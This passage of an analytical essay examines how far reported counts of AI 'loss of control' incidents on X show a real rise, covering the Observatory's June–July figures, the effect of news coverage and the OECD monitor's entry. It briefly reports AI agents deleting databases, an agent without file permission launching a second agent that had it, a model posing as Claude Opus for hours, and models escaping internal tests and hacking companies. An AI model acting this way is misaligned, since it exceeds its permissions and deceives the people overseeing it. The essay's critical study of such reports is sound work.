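Neither comparison series measures how much people used AI agents, which are systems that can run commands, edit files and send messages. People may also complain on X about chatbots that can't do things like delete a database. The paper lists nine launches of agentic models or tools between November and March, including OpenClaw, the free agent software behind the gym and email cases. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks, according to *Agents of Chaos*. One person can register many agents, so this count is a poor measure of use, but it suggests that use was growing much faster than posts about AI.

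Incidents per screened report rose 2.9-fold. If agent use rose by the same factor, the rate of misbehaviour per use need not have changed. That would require use to grow by about 30% a month for four months, which is fast but believable for new products. If use grew only 50% over the whole period, misbehaviour per use nearly doubled. Developers could probably say which figure is closer, since they can count how often people run their agents.

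Dividing by screened reports, like any adjustment for attention, could also remove part of a real rise. This problem affects the 1.7-fold series more than the 1.3-fold one, because misbehaviour affects the number of posts about misbehaviour more directly than the number of general complaints. Dividing by the general posts gives a 3.9-fold rise.

The search terms may also account for some of the growth. They include "openclaw", "clawdbot" and "moltbook", names that few people would have typed in October. A list written in March will tend to favour products that were popular then. The effect is probably small, because the list also includes older names such as "bard" and general terms such as "ai" and "chatbot". The team could measure it by repeating the count with only the general terms.

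Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede most of this. They list more capable models, wider adoption of agents, changes in reporting and changes in the models' tendencies as possible causes, and state that their method cannot reliably track those tendencies over time. They also warn that X over-represents technology professionals, and that reports from companies may be missing because staff can't share confidential work. But their discussion section still opens with "Scheming-related incidents are increasing sharply", which drops the distinction between incidents and reports of them.

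### The near doubling in July

The second claim reached the public on 28 August. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, gives the most numbers: 158 incidents in June, 306 in July and 338 in the 30 days to 7 August. Placed beside the paper's figures, they look like this:

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October – 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
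| 13 November – 8 February | 314 | 3.6 |
| 9 February – 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June | 158 | 5.3 |
| July | 306 | 9.9 |
| 9 July – 7 August | 338 | 11.3 |

Recorded incidents almost certainly increased from June to July. The July count is 94% higher, or 87% higher per day, since July is a day longer. If incidents are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two monthly counts is 1.6 to 2.3. Monthly totals probably vary more than that, because daily counts in the first study varied more than they would if incidents were independent, and an active week can raise several days at once. If the variance is three times the mean, the interval is 1.4 to 2.7. The rise would also remain statistically significant after correcting for all nine month-to-month comparisons since October.

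The increase returned the daily number of cases to roughly its level in February and March, five months earlier, after the rate had fallen by nearly half. A reader who saw only The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) would probably think the rate had climbed steeply to a new high.

The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports a record about 7% above the previous peak of 10.5 incidents a day, set in March. If both peaks are 30-day averages, the interval for that difference runs from a fall of 8% to a rise of 25%, even assuming incidents are independent. The count is a record, but the data don't show that the underlying level was higher than in March.

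It is unclear whether June was unusually quiet, because the start date of the Observatory's cumulative total is ambiguous. The Observatory had identified 1,664 incidents by 9 August. If that total goes back to October 2025, subtracting the known periods leaves about 5 incidents a day from mid-March to the end of May. In that case, June was an ordinary month, and July clearly departed from the level of the previous three and a half months. Eastern Eye and the headline in IT之家 both attribute the total to 2026 alone. If they are right, that period averaged about 7 incidents a day and June was a lull. These estimates are rough, and they assume that the Observatory hasn't revised its earlier counts. Published totals for April and May would settle the question.

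### Rival explanations for July

The news may have prompted more people to report. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes how AI models escaped internal tests and hacked companies, in a story that begins on 16 July. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler dates disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to between 21 July and 4 August, entirely within the record 30-day window. None of those incidents happened in ordinary commercial use, and the Observatory excludes tests from its count, although it acknowledges that its filter for them is imperfect. The incidents therefore probably raised the count less by being included in it than by prompting people to report other incidents. A developer whose agent ignored an instruction might have just restored the files in June but posted a screenshot in late July.

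The published totals were 306 incidents for July and 338 for the 30 days from 9 July, so the first seven days of August had 32 more incidents than the first eight days of July. The count was therefore still high, and probably rising, after the disclosures. This is consistent with the attention explanation, but also with agents misbehaving more or doing more work. Daily counts would be more informative, because if they had already climbed by 10 July, the later news could not have caused that part of the rise.

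The April paper compared incidents with the volume of posts, and the same comparison for June and July would help most. If screened reports also doubled in July, the more likely explanation would be attention or wider use. If they rose by only a tenth, something about the incidents probably changed. News coverage of the August figures doesn't include this comparison.

It also doesn't mention whether the Observatory changed its method between March and July. Staff have good reason to add search terms as new products appear, and they may have replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with a newer model. Either change could alter the count, particularly since three-quarters of the original incidents were at the minimum score. There is no evidence that a change produced the July rise, but a near doubling between two months shouldn't go into a speech until the Observatory has confirmed that it counted both months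 the same way.

Eastern Eye also reports the Observatory's statement that a growing proportion of incidents are more severe, because of the degree of deception or misalignment involved, but gives no figure. The main score in the April paper measured the strength of the evidence as well as the behaviour, so the average could rise because screenshots became clearer. Shaffer Shane and colleagues meant the score for deciding which cases to investigate first. Only 30 incidents scored 7 or more in the first five months, about six a month. At that rate, even a doubling of serious cases would be hard to distinguish from chance.

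### How the OECD's monitor recorded the rise

The OECD's monitor logged coverage of the second study as an event, as it had with the first. Its entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, labels the news of 306 incidents as one "AI Incident", so the monitor includes another database's statistical claim as a data point.

The monitor's AI-generated explanation for the label refers to "injury to persons via cyberattacks" and describes the harms as "direct and significant", although the Observatory had stressed that most of its cases caused no significant harm. The explanation also doesn't match the entry's own harm categories, which are "public interest" and "psychological". The monitor seems to have recorded a news story about 306 mostly minor cases, with some background on cyberattacks, as a single serious attack on people.

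One extra entry hardly affects the OECD's total, but it means that an official who cites the Observatory and the OECD's monitor as two independent signs of growing risk may be counting some of the same posts on X twice. The OECD could avoid this by classifying stories about statistics separately from stories about events, since the cases behind a statistic may already be in the database or may not meet its definition.

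### Criticism and the authors' replies

Some critics reject the idea of scheming altogether. In an opinion column on Sify responding to the April paper, one writes that "No AI is scheming, cheating or lying" and that readers should watch the companies instead. Shaffer Shane and colleagues anticipate a milder version of this objection. They call the boundary between pursuing a different goal and following instructions badly "inherently blurred", and they told the scoring model to assume a mundane error when in doubt. They also acknowledge that incompetence may better explain several of the most damaging cases, such as deleted databases. Someone who has lost two years of records is harmed whatever the agent's motive, but the motive matters a great deal to a reader who takes "loss of control" to mean an AI system resisting its operators.

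Another objection is that people can fake screenshots or exaggerate. The paper replies that links to shared chats can't be doctored, that the scoring penalises jokes and promotions, and that Britain's Yellow Card scheme for reporting drug side effects is useful even though nobody can guarantee that every report is accurate. The analogy is good, but it supports a narrower use of the data than the Observatory's, because drug regulators use such reports to spot possible problems, not to measure trends in harm.

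The Observatory also notes that its figures are probably too low, because a case enters the data only if somebody notices it and posts about it on X. The number of cases is surely undercounted, but the trend could still be misleading if the share of cases that people post about has changed.

Shaffer Shane's best reply concerns a different claim, that AI misbehaves only in tests. According to Eastern Eye, he thinks some people believe this, and the Observatory's cases are good evidence against it. In one, an agent that lacked permission to change files started a second agent that had it. In another, a model that had failed to start Claude Opus pretended to be Opus for seven hours. A few authentic cases would be enough to show that such things happen in ordinary use, whether or not the monthly totals rise.

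Alongside the August figures, the Centre called for compulsory reporting by AI companies and emergency powers to restrict AI services. The case for compulsory reporting doesn't depend on a doubling, because uncertainty about the trend is itself a reason to collect better data. Emergency powers are a larger step, and ministers who wanted to justify them by a growing danger would need evidence of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, which posts on X can't provide.

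### Headlines the evidence supports

For the August figures, an accurate headline would be "Reported cases of AI disobeying or deceiving users return to March levels". The first paragraph could then read:

The Loss of Control Observatory found 306 cases in posts on X in July, up from 158 in June and close to the 319 it found in the 32 days to 12 March. Most caused no serious harm. The figures do not show whether AI agents misbehave more often, because nobody has published how much their use grew, and news about AI escaping tests may have led more people to report cases.

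This is less exciting than "nearly double in a month", but it keeps both numbers. An editor who wants the doubling in the headline could write "Reports of AI disobeying users nearly double after quieter June", which still makes clear that the figures count reports and that the comparison starts from a lower month.

The April claim can be worded more strongly because it came with comparison series. It could read, "Reports on X of AI disobeying or deceiving users rose about fivefold between October and March, much faster than complaints about AI." An increase per use would be at most a "signal" on the graded scale suggested earlier, because it rests on one source and an analysis that was not registered in advance. The Observatory could test it by fixing its search terms, scoring model and comparison series now, then applying them to the next six months of posts alongside usage figures from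 at least one large developer.
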